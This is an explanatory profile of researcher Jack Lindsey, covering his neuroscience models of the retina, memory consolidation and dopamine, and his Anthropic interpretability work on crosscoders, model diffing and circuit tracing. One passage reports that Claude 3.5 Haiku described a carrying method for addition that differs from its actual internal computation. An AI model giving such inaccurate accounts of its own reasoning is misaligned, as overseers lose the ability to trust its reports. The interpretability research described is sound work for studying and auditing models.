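# Jack Lindsey: from computational neuroscience to interpretability research at Anthropic

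## Stanford: first research and a model of the eye and visual cortex

Jack Lindsey is a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. He studies what happens inside such models as they produce text. According to his web page, he studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford University, then did a doctorate at Columbia University's Center for Theoretical Neuroscience before joining Anthropic. His student research mostly used artificial neural networks as models of brains.

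### Neurons, networks and interpretability

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when those signals add up to enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. Neurons meet at synapses, and a strong synapse passes on more of the sender's influence than a weak one. An artificial neuron is a small calculation that borrows this arrangement. It takes in a set of numbers, multiplies each by a connection weight (the counterpart of a synapse's strength), adds the products and turns the sum into one output number. In the networks that matter for this section, the usual rule is:

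activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result is the neuron's activation, which measures how strongly it responds to a given input. Engineers arrange artificial neurons in layers, so that the activations of one layer become the inputs of the next. A training algorithm starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the right answer on many examples, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

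Replacing negative sums with zero lets a network respond to combinations of inputs that no weighted sum picks out. Without this step, a network of any depth would be linear, so its output would be a single weighted sum of its inputs and extra layers would add nothing.

A computational neuroscientist writes mathematical models of nervous systems and checks them against recordings from animals. Artificial neural networks suit this work because a researcher can read every weight and activation and rebuild the network with one part changed. Comparing these networks with the brain risks circularity, though. The review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) points out that designers deliberately built in several similarities to the brain, so the networks must also match the visual system in ways nobody engineered.

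Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how this produces its behaviour. Its researchers examine the same weights and activations, but to explain the network itself rather than to model a brain.

### Degrees and mentors

The Krell Institute lists Lindsey as a graduate fellow from 2019 to 2023. Its record shows a bachelor's degree in mathematics and a master's in computer science from Stanford, with the year 2019. His papers from his Stanford years span the fields of three mentors.

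The cognitive scientist Jay McClelland supervised Lindsey's earliest research. In *Pre-training Attention Mechanisms*, Lindsey (2017) studied a network that views an image through a series of small glimpses, and found that it classified handwritten digits more accurately if it was first trained on where to look. He and Mika Jain, also at Stanford, then combined a store of individual past examples with slower statistical learning, following a theory of human memory that McClelland had helped create. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (Jain and Lindsey, 2018) and a companion paper, *Semiparametric Reinforcement Learning* (2018), both report that the network relied on its stored examples more early in training than later.

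In the summer of 2018, Lindsey joined the Stanford Bio-X undergraduate research programme, where the neurobiologist Shaul Druckmann mentored him. The project was on recurrent circuits, in which activity loops back to the neurons that produced it. Lindsey's list of publications includes a 2021 paper in *Cell* on networks in the frontal cortex, which Druckmann co-authored.

Lindsey worked on vision in the group of Surya Ganguli, a theorist at Stanford who was also at Google Brain. Lindsey wrote two papers about the retina with Ganguli, Samuel Ocko and Stéphane Deny. Both start from an old idea about why the retina works as it does.

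### Efficient coding in the retina

Light falls on photoreceptors at the back of the eye. Their signals pass through intermediate cells to the ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (Virgili and Marre, 2025) reports that roughly a hundred million photoreceptors feed about one million ganglion cells. The ganglion cells' signals then travel through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1.

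A visual neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark in an image that makes the neuron respond. A typical ganglion cell has a centre-surround receptive field, which is either a bright spot within a dark ring (an ON cell) or a dark spot within a bright ring (an OFF cell). Typical V1 neurons respond to an edge or bar at a particular angle.

Efficient coding is the hypothesis that a sensory system transmits as much information as it can about natural scenes while using as few resources as possible. Virgili and Marre explain that deriving a prediction from it requires specifying what the system maximises, which resources it has to limit, the statistics of the natural input, and the form of the neurons' responses. The approach explains centre-surround receptive fields well. Neighbouring points in a scene tend to be about equally bright, so a cell that subtracts the surround from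 the centre avoids repeating information that neighbouring cells send.

In *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding* (2018), Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues used the hypothesis to ask why the retina has several types of ganglion cell. They treated each type as a grid of identical filters, and looked for the filters that let a decoder recover the most of a natural movie for a given amount of firing. The power in natural movies falls off roughly as 1/(k²ω²), where k measures how fine a pattern is and ω how fast it changes. Most of the power lies in coarse patterns that change quickly and fine patterns that change slowly, and one filter shape covers both poorly. Two specialised types achieved the same reconstruction error as one type, 0.5%, with 33% less total firing. They resembled the two main types in the primate retina: parasol cells, which are sparse, fast and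 have large receptive fields, and midget cells, which are dense, slow and have small ones. With a single fitted parameter, the theory also matched how the share of midget cells changes across the human retina. The advantage of two types depends on how energy use rises with firing rate. The proof holds only if energy use is proportional to the firing rate raised to a power below 2. Some earlier theories had used exactly 2, but Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues argue for 1 on metabolic grounds.

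The same theory did not fit the mouse well. The mouse's most numerous ganglion cell is a nonlinear detector that probably warns of predators overhead, which is hard to reconcile with a retina meant to transmit the whole image.

### One network for the eye and the cortex

*A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex* (Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues, 2019) addressed this difficulty and an older one. Lindsey or his co-authors presented it as a talk at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Efficient coding could produce both the centre-surround fields of the retina and the oriented fields of V1, but theorists derived them by assuming that evolution economised on different things in each, such as synapses in the retina and firing rate in V1. Nobody had a good explanation for this difference. Lindsey and his colleagues replaced the goal of preserving information with that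 of recognising objects, and asked whether anatomy could account for the two kinds of field.

The model was one network in two parts. The "retina" had two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and the grid of neurons that share a filter is a channel, which the paper treats as the counterpart of one ganglion cell type. The first layer had 32 channels. The second, which represented the output to the optic nerve, had 32, 4, 2 or 1. The "cortex" had between zero and four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two non-convolutional layers that gave a score for each of ten categories. The researchers trained the network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of objects and animals, such as trucks and frogs. They trained ten networks for each configuration, each from different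 random weights. Reducing the number of output channels or cortical layers lowered accuracy.

To find a receptive field, they gave the trained network a blank image and calculated how much a neuron's activation would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter. In symbols, for an image x close to blank,

a(x) ≈ a(blank) + Σ gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂a/∂xᵢ

and the map of all the g's is the receptive field. Physiologists do something very similar when they show an animal flickering random noise and average the frames that came before each spike. For faint noise the two procedures are mathematically equivalent, which is what allowed a direct comparison between the model and real cells. The method gives only a linear approximation, so the team repeated it from random starting images. The retina's output and the first cortical layer gave much the same fields each time, while the second cortical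 layer did not, much as the "complex" cells of V1 respond to several different patterns.

With 32 output channels, the retina's fields were mostly oriented, as they usually are in the early layers of image-recognition networks. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, centre-surround fields appeared at the retina's output and oriented fields in the layer after it. The exception was the model with no convolutional layers in its cortex, where the retinal fields varied from one run to the next and were hard to interpret. To measure how oriented each neuron's field was, the researchers found the bar that excited it most, turned the bar ninety degrees, and took the ratio of the two responses, so that a perfectly round field scores 1. In networks with one output channel and two cortical layers, the first cortical layer averaged 3.05 and the retina 1.56, which made the retina's fields rounder than random noise,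 which averaged 1.97.

Several controls narrowed down the cause. A second narrow layer, representing the relay in the thalamus, also developed centre-surround fields, and orientation selectivity appeared only where the network widened again. When the researchers gave every retinal neuron its own filter, which limited the number of neurons but not the number of cell types, centre-surround fields still emerged and the neurons fell into ON and OFF clusters. The model's retina is a bottleneck compared with the 32 channels on either side of it, but a single channel has as many neurons as the image has pixels. It therefore never compresses the image as the eye must, with a hundred million photoreceptors feeding a million fibres.

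### Deep cortex, linear retina

The depth of the cortex affected how linear the retina was. To measure this, the team fitted a weighted sum of pixels to predict each retinal response on 8,000 images and tested it on another 2,000. With four cortical layers and one output channel, the retina was nearly linear, and the weighted sum accounted for about 90% of the variance. As the team removed cortical layers, the fit got worse and a decoder recovered less of the original image from the retina's output, but a simple classifier could use that output to tell the categories apart more easily.

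The paper's explanation is a trade-off between extracting features early and preserving detail. A shallow cortex has little capacity to extract useful features, so training moves some of that work into the retina, at the expense of detail. A deep cortex can do the work later and benefits from a more faithful image. The same trade-off appeared within single networks with four output channels, where more linear channels separated the categories less well. The increase in linearity with cortical depth depended on the narrow output. With 32 channels, linearity peaked at one cortical layer and then fell.

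Applied to animals, the model predicts that small vertebrates such as salamanders and frogs should have retinas that extract features, while primate retinas should mostly relay the scene. Midget cells, which are close to linear, make up half of all primate ganglion cells and over 95% of those in the central retina. In the mouse, the most common type of ganglion cell detects predators. Both facts fit the prediction, but researchers knew them before the model existed, so they are better seen as facts the model can explain than as a test it passed.

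Lindsey and his coauthors note that parasol cells in primates are nonlinear, which makes it difficult to draw firm conclusions about species. They call for recordings of complete ganglion cell populations in different species responding to the same natural scenes. Their model had at most four retinal cell types, while a real retina has twenty or thirty. They trained it only on still images, although most of the feature detectors that physiologists have identified respond to motion.

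### Later tests

Recordings since 2019 have made the contrast between species look less sharp. In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses* (2021), Karamanlis and Gollisch found both linear and nonlinear cells in the mouse when they used natural images, as others had in the macaque. Karamanlis and colleagues at the University of Göttingen then compared marmosets, which are small monkeys, with mice in *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (2025). They report that gaze shifts trigger correlated firing in both animals because ganglion cells pool their inputs nonlinearly, and that some cell types therefore depart from efficient coding. Virgili and Marre also stress that strong nonlinearity occurs in the primate retina. These findings weaken the simple picture of a linear primate eye, though they don't refute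 a prediction about proportions. Settling the matter would take the complete recordings that Lindsey and colleagues asked for.

Because anyone can retrain the model, Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020) could test the claim about the bottleneck more directly. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, they built a colour version and trained 2,490 networks across nine settings. When a layer was narrow, almost all its cells became opponent in both space and colour, meaning that some stimuli excited them and others inhibited them. This supports the idea that architecture shapes the kind of function a layer learns. The results for the next layer are harder to explain. They found its cells mostly non-opponent, although by their own definition an oriented cell is spatially opponent. They classified cells by a different method, which may account for the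 mismatch.

A sharper challenge comes from Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*. In standard training, the error signal travels backwards through the same connections that carry the image forwards, so a narrow layer restricts both. To separate the two effects, Hanut and Kadmon first kept every layer wide and restricted only the error signal that reached the retina, and centre-surround fields appeared. They then restored the narrow output but sent the retina a full error signal by another route, and the fields were oriented.

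Lindsey and colleagues had concluded that the narrow output was enough to explain the difference between retina and cortex, but on this evidence it is enough only under one way of training. Hanut and Kadmon add that there is no evidence of error signals running from the cortex or thalamus back to a living retina. The 2019 paper uses training as a substitute for natural selection, not for learning in the eye, so this objection has less force against it. But natural selection does not send error signals backwards through a network either, so the round receptive fields may be due as much to the training method as to the optic nerve.

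## Columbia: a doctorate on how brains learn and remember

In the retina model, training a network was a substitute for evolution. At Columbia, Lindsey studied how a living brain changes as it learns. Much of his work there concerned synaptic plasticity, the way experience changes the strength of connections between neurons.

His adviser at the Center for Theoretical Neuroscience was Ashok Litwin-Kumar, whom Columbia lists as an assistant professor of neuroscience. He held a Computational Science Graduate Fellowship from the US Department of Energy. According to the Krell Institute, he did his practicum in 2021 under Brad Aimone at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. He worked on sequence memory and prediction using Loihi, a chip that imitates spiking neurons and can change its own connection strengths as it runs. Lindsey and Aimone published a short paper on this work in 2022. On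 his web page, Lindsey also lists, without dates, work on deep learning hardware at the chip company Cerebras Systems and on neuromotor interfaces at Meta. These interfaces let people control computers through the nerve signals that drive their muscles.

In a Simons Foundation profile written in his second year, Lindsey said his projects included the consolidation of long-term memory and the role of dopamine in learning. Each project led to a theory that he published with Litwin-Kumar.

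### A gate on long-term memory

New learning changes synapses that already hold older memories, so a brain that learns quickly also tends to forget quickly. Earlier theorists, including Stefano Fusi, addressed this by giving each model synapse extra internal states, which made some changes harder to reverse than others. Many animals also divide learning and remembering between two brain areas. In mammals, the hippocampus stores memories that later come to depend on the neocortex. A zebra finch needs a region called LMAN to learn changes to its song, but after days of practice it can sing the new version without LMAN. Fruit flies keep short-term and long-term memories of smells in different parts of the mushroom body, a learning centre in the fly brain.

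Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2023) argued in *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* that a second area lets the brain be selective about what it keeps, which better synapses could not do. They presented the idea at the COSYNE conference in March 2022 and posted a preprint that December. The journal *eLife* published the final version in July 2024.

The model has a short-term store and a long-term store, each with its own synapses. In the simplest version, every synapse is either strong (+1) or weak (−1). A memory is a list of target values, one for each synapse, and when it arrives, each synapse that differs from its target switches with some probability p. The strength of recall is the overlap between the current synapses w and the memory w*:

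r = w · w* = w₁w*₁ + w₂w*₂ + …

Suppose eight of ten synapses match the memory. Then r = 8 − 2 = 6. A new, random memory would match about half of the synapses, so its r would average zero and typically differ from zero by √10, or about 3.2. The paper measures recall by the signal-to-noise ratio, which here is 6 divided by 3.2, or about 1.9.

The short-term store learns from every experience, but the long-term store learns only when recall in the short-term store reaches a threshold, θ. The first time something happens, the short-term store has no trace of it to recall, so the long-term store usually doesn't change. If it happens again before the short-term trace has faded, recall reaches θ and the long-term store learns from it too.

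### Why repetition wins

A larger example shows how strongly the gate favours repetition. After a single presentation, the signal-to-noise ratio of recall in a store of N such synapses fades as

m(t) ≈ √N · p · e^(−pt)

With 7,350 synapses and p = 0.1, it starts at about 8.6 and drops to 3 after ten or eleven steps. In an example with a threshold of 3, one memory recurs at random, once every 100 steps on average, and every other step brings a random memory that never returns. About 10% of the repeats come soon enough to open the gate. A one-off memory opens it only by chance, about 0.135% of the time. Over 100,000 steps, roughly 100 of the 1,000 repeats and 134 of the 99,000 one-off memories reach the long-term store. The recurring memory therefore accounts for 43% of what reaches the long-term store, up from 1% of experience.

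In general, if τ is the average gap between repeats, the gap in terms of updates to the long-term store is

τ_LTM ≈ τ × (1 − Φ(θ)) / P(I < m⁻¹(θ))

Here 1 − Φ(θ) is the chance that a one-off memory passes the gate, and P(I < m⁻¹(θ)) is the chance that a repeat comes soon enough to pass. The example gives 100 × 0.00135 / 0.1 = 1.35. The published equation inverts the fraction, which contradicts the argument around it. The drawback is that the long-term store misses 90% of the repeats, but this matters little for a memory that keeps coming back.

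Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar also worked out how long the gaps between repeats can be. Their "learnable timescale" is the longest average gap at which the system still recalls a memory at a chosen strength 90% of the time. With simple two-state synapses, this timescale grows in proportion to the number of repeats if there is a gate, but hardly grows without one. In the most elaborate synapse model they tested, the timescale also grows in proportion without a gate, but it is much shorter.

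The gate helps most when repeats come in bursts, as when someone studies a subject intensively and then drops it. The learnable timescale then grows as R^(1/k), where R is the number of repeats and k is below 1 for bursty repetition. At k = 0.5, ten times as many repeats allow average gaps a hundred times longer. Under the limit the paper derives for any mechanism that works within individual synapses, the gaps could be only about ten times longer, apart from logarithmic factors.

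A brain would need some way to compute r. Although r depends on every synapse in the store, it reduces to a simple quantity for several common learning rules. If the synapses learn to predict a correct answer, r measures how accurate the prediction was. If they learn from reward, r is the reward multiplied by the animal's confidence in the action it chose. If they store patterns of activity, r measures how familiar the pattern is. In each case, a single number sent to the whole long-term store would be enough to control its learning.

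The theory can also explain why spacing out practice helps memory. In some environments, even unimportant events repeat several times in quick succession, so very strong recall is a poor sign that a memory is worth keeping. The best gate then opens only for recall of intermediate strength, and events repeated at intermediate intervals are the most likely to enter long-term memory. Experiments on flies, rodents and humans have also found that memory is best at intermediate spacing.

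### Evidence and reviewers' objections

The closest biological match to the model is a fruit fly circuit that Awata and colleagues described in 2019. An output neuron in the short-term part of the mushroom body inhibits a dopamine neuron that enables learning in the long-term part. When the fly learns to avoid a smell, the output neuron's activity falls, so it inhibits the dopamine neuron less and long-term learning can proceed. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar call this a precise implementation of their model. Their other evidence is less direct. In songbirds, for instance, the degree of consolidation correlates with how well the bird is performing. They acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to test the theory.

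One *eLife* reviewer called the link to experiments "rather weak" and asked for predictions that would distinguish the theory from its rivals, as well as a comparison with a more sophisticated model of consolidation. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar replied that a comparison is tricky because most other models do not aim to retain memories that recur intermittently. That is a reasonable answer about the comparison, but it doesn't supply the predictions. They matter because several mechanisms could make consolidation speed up as performance improves.

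Another reviewer pointed out that in most models of learning, synaptic changes stop once the animal has mastered the task, and consolidation would then stop too. The reply was that a memory in this theory is a set of target strengths rather than changes, so it still exists when the synapses have reached their targets. The paper does not analyse learning driven by a continuous error signal, so it remains open whether the theory works in that case.

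Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar conceded a more basic limitation: the model cannot consolidate anything after a single experience. Animals, by contrast, can learn from one frightening event. In the published paper, they suggest that salience and reward also influence what enters long-term memory, but they don't model either.

### Dopamine when several brain regions share control

Lindsey's other main theory concerns the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine into the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, where it regulates synaptic plasticity. In the standard account, dopamine signals a reward prediction error, the difference between how well things went and how well the animal expected them to go:

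δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

In this equation, r is the reward just received, V is the animal's learned estimate of the reward still to come, and γ slightly discounts future rewards. Dopamine neurons respond in roughly this way, firing more after an unexpected reward, hardly reacting to an expected one, and firing less when an expected reward fails to arrive.

The standard model uses δ to train both V and the policy, which is the basal ganglia's preferred action, μ, in each situation. When the animal takes action a, μ changes in proportion to δ × (a − μ). A better result than expected moves μ towards a, and a worse one moves it away. This works when the basal ganglia choose the actions, because the actions then scatter around μ. But the motor cortex and the cerebellum also control movement, and they may repeatedly produce actions far from μ. Each worse-than-expected result then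 moves μ further from those actions, which makes the next change larger. Computer scientists call learning from another controller's actions off-policy learning, and many standard algorithms handle it badly.

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar, in *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies* (2022), proposed that dopamine carries an additional term:

δ⁺ = δ + (1/σ²) ‖a − μ‖²

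They call the new term action surprise. It is the squared distance between the action taken and the one the basal ganglia would have preferred, with σ setting its weight. The formula follows from assuming that an action's expected value falls with its distance from the preferred action. If V is 10 and the action surprise is 3, the action's expected value is 7. An outcome worth 9 then gives a standard prediction error of −1, which moves the preference away from the action. The new error is +2, which moves the preference closer, because the outcome was better than the expected 7. If the outcome is worth only 4, the new error is −3 and the preference moves away. The basal ganglia can therefore learn from another region without simply copying it.

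The pair tested this on two simulated tasks, moving to a target in an open square and reaching with a two-jointed arm. A separate network with no training, moderate training or expert training stood in for the other brain regions. When the two networks shared control, the basal ganglia network learned faster and performed better with action surprise than without it. When the other network made every decision, the versions with only a reward prediction error failed completely, while the version with action surprise learned both tasks, even from a controller that acted at random. That version also did slightly better than the standard model when the basal ganglia network had sole control.

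### Comparison with recordings

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar made no recordings of their own and compared the model with published recordings only in general terms. Other researchers had found that dopamine activity rises at the start of a movement, sometimes follows acceleration, and reveals little about which movement the animal is making. They also found that the activity accompanying a lever press declines with practice. The model reproduces all of this. Action surprise depends on how far an action is from the preferred one but not on the direction, and it shrinks as the basal ganglia learn to make the same choices as the other regions.

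Movement-related dopamine signals are also stronger in the upper (dorsal) striatum, which helps select actions, than in the lower (ventral) striatum, which estimates value. To explain this, the model needs a further term that makes the basal ganglia partly imitate the other controller. In simulations, this term sped up learning from an expert.

A direct test would require recording dopamine, behaviour and the contributions of several brain regions at the same time, and according to the paper, nobody had done this. In the closest experiment, reported the same year, Greenstreet and colleagues found a signal resembling action surprise in dopamine neurons that project to the rear of the striatum, and showed that these neurons influence learning.

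Other recordings fit the model less well. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* reports that some dopamine neurons in mice respond to choices towards the side opposite the recording site, and that reward prediction error cannot account for this response. This supports the case for an additional signal, but action surprise has no preferred direction, so the model alone doesn't explain why the side matters.

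Work by the neuroscience group Dudlab challenges the part of the model that Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar kept, in which dopamine acts as an error signal. The group found that manipulating dopamine had several effects that were inconsistent with value learning. A network model in which dopamine sets the rate of learning, rather than signaling error, predicted these effects. In both accounts, dopamine trains the policy directly.

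### Other papers

Lindsey continued working on the striatum after his fellowship ended. In *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (2025), Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues identified a contradiction between models of learning in the striatum and the plasticity rules that experimenters have measured there, and proposed a way to resolve it. With Kevin Mizes, Sean Escola and Bence Ölveczky, he also studied how control of practised movements is divided between brain regions. Their 2024 paper in *Nature Neuroscience* reports that the motor cortex's role in a sequence of movements depends on how flexible the animal has to be.

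Lindsey's other papers from these years range from anatomy to the theory of artificial networks. He was the second author of a 2020 paper in *eLife* on the connectome, or map of neurons and the synapses between them, of the adult fly's mushroom body. With Elias Issa, he compared how far the primate visual system and artificial networks represent different properties of a scene, such as an object's identity and its position, in separate patterns of activity. He, Matteo Alleman and Fusi studied how representational geometry, the arrangement of a network's activity patterns relative to one another, depends on the task and on the network's nonlinearity. With Samuel Lippl, he studied how learning several tasks together differs from learning one and then adapting to another.

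## Joining Anthropic: crosscoders, circuit tracing and the main collaborators

Lindsey moved from neuroscience to Anthropic around the spring of 2024. He said in *AI "psychology," with Jack Lindsey* (2026), a podcast interview recorded that April, that he had joined about two years earlier. The interviewer was his father, Brink Lindsey, who works at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

Lindsey said a big reason for the move was that "real neuroscience is just way too hard". An experimenter can record only some of an animal's neurons, for a limited time, and has to get the animal to do the task. In a language model, a researcher can record every neuron all the time and repeat any task as often as needed. He added that even with complete access, researchers still don't really understand what happens inside these models.

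His father also asked how studying animal brains qualified him to understand a language model. "I'm not sure it does," he replied. When his father pressed him, he said that brains and language models both consist of simple units in a network, and that neuroscientists spend a lot of time thinking about how such units together produce behaviour. The details of the neurons and connections differ a great deal. His old mentors Shaul Druckmann and Ashok Litwin-Kumar both reviewed drafts of the two main papers he worked on in his first year or so at Anthropic.

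### Features and steering

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Claude is a transformer, the standard design for such models. It holds a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers then process it at each token, using artificial neurons much like those in Lindsey's retina model.

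Studying these neurons one at a time works poorly, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise, such as rabbits or the number seven. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time.

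A feature may be present without affecting what the model writes. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means adding or removing an activation pattern while the model runs. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, strengthening the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude mention the bridge constantly.

### One concept in many layers

Lindsey's first major publication at Anthropic dealt with a weakness of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually trained one for each layer, but a concept often persists through many layers, so the autoencoders found it repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed an alternative, the crosscoder, which learns one set of features for all the layers together. In the paper's hypothetical example, separate autoencoders would need 13 features to describe three concepts,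 while a crosscoder would ideally need three.

Let aₗ be the model's activations at layer l. The crosscoder combines all the layers into one list of feature activations, f, and then tries to rebuild each layer from that list:

f = max(0, Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b)

âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ

Training adjusts the weights E and D and the constants b and c to minimise

loss = Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (Σₗ ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that pushes most features to zero on any given piece of text, and λ sets its weight. Dₗ,ᵢ is the pattern that feature i contributes to layer l, and ‖Dₗ,ᵢ‖ is the size of that pattern. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and contributes a pattern of size 1 to each of three layers. Its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6, the same as the total for three separate features, one per layer. Merging the three into one therefore doesn't reduce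 the penalty, but it frees two places in the crosscoder's dictionary for other concepts.

The trade-off resembles the one between accuracy and firing in Lindsey's first retina paper.

On a small 18-layer model, a crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, but it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest in one layer and faded gradually in the layers around it. Their patterns also changed from layer to layer, which suggests that the model does more than pass concepts along unchanged.

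### Comparing two models

A crosscoder can also take its input from two models instead of two layers. Researchers call this use model diffing, after the software practice of reviewing only what has changed since the last version. Lindsey and colleagues trace the idea to a team at OpenAI in 2018 that included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic and co-authored the crosscoder work. In a 2019 talk, Olah presented it as a safety strategy that would let auditors concentrate on how a model differs from a well-understood predecessor.

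The team tried this on Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of two versions, one from before and one from after finetuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For each feature, they compared the size of its pattern in the two versions. The features fell into three clear groups: a large one shared by both versions, and two of between four and five thousand features, each exclusive to one version. Some features found only in the earlier version represented the kind of conversation that Claude's training discourages.

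Those examples were hand-picked, and the team could not readily interpret most of the exclusive features. In a follow-up, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, including Lindsey and Olah, found that exclusive features tend to be active on a lot of text and to mix several meanings. This is a serious problem for auditing, because these are the features an auditor would most want to interpret. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders for a different purpose, comparing successive snapshots of one model to follow how its features emerge during training.

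### Circuit tracing

Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from one to the next. On 27 March 2025 the team published two papers on this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for following a model's computation on one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

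Lindsey's four most visible collaborators in this period all worked on both of these papers. Emmanuel Ameisen, Wes Gurnee and Josh Batson were core contributors, and Batson was the contact for correspondence. Olah was a co-author, and he and Batson had also co-written the crosscoder paper. Lindsey was a core contributor to the methods paper and the lead contributor to the study of Haiku.

The method begins with a replacement model, in which features replace the original model's MLP neurons. To get these features, the researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the crosscoder they had tried in 2024. Each feature takes input from one layer and helps reproduce the output of the MLP neurons in that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. On the 18-layer model, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of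 cases, excluding tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

A copy that matches the original model half of the time is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the researchers make a corrected copy for each prompt. They fix its attention patterns at the original model's values and add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show how much the features leave unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and departs from it further away. The receptive fields in Lindsey's retina model were also approximations of this kind.

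The next step is the attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on that prompt. With attention fixed, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t. A source with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. An algorithm removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A researcher then groups related features and labels the groups by hand.

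The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by steering the original. Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and added those for California, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step reasoning.

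In this check, direct effects before a chosen layer must agree with the graph, because the steering procedure holds activations at their altered values up to that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

In the best-known result, Haiku came up with possible rhymes before writing a line of poetry. Because Haiku produces one token at a time, the team had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing back from "rabbit", they found important activity at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features at the word "it" activated features for similar sounds, which then activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

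When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They also tried suppressing the features for both words and adding one for "green" from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the final word only at the line break.

The planned word also affected the middle of the line. As Haiku generated "like", the "rabbit" features promoted other features that are active before comparisons. When "rabbit" was suppressed, Haiku replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit". This is the strongest evidence for planning, because it shows Haiku building a sentence towards an ending it has not yet written.

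The team then added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one printed example, the intervention was strong enough to override the rhyme, and Haiku followed a first line ending in "light" with one ending in "verdant green". One of the listed successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the count may include near-synonyms.

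The 70% figure measures how well a planted word controls the line, and is only weak evidence of how often Haiku plans unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word. In the 2026 interview, Lindsey used the rabbit example to answer the charge that language models only predict the next word, which he compared to saying that a musician only plays the next note.

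Another case study compared how Haiku adds numbers with how it explains its method. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another determined that it ended in 5, and the two results combined to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

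### How much the method can explain

Lindsey and colleagues published examples where their method worked. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

The method's largest known gap is that it doesn't explain attention. Because it fixes the attention patterns, it can show what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph links this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model attended to the right token. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it picking option B through a feature for text after "(B)", but not how it identified 1945 as the correct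 answer.

The replacement may also reach the right answer in the wrong way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same small changes in the corrected copy and the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

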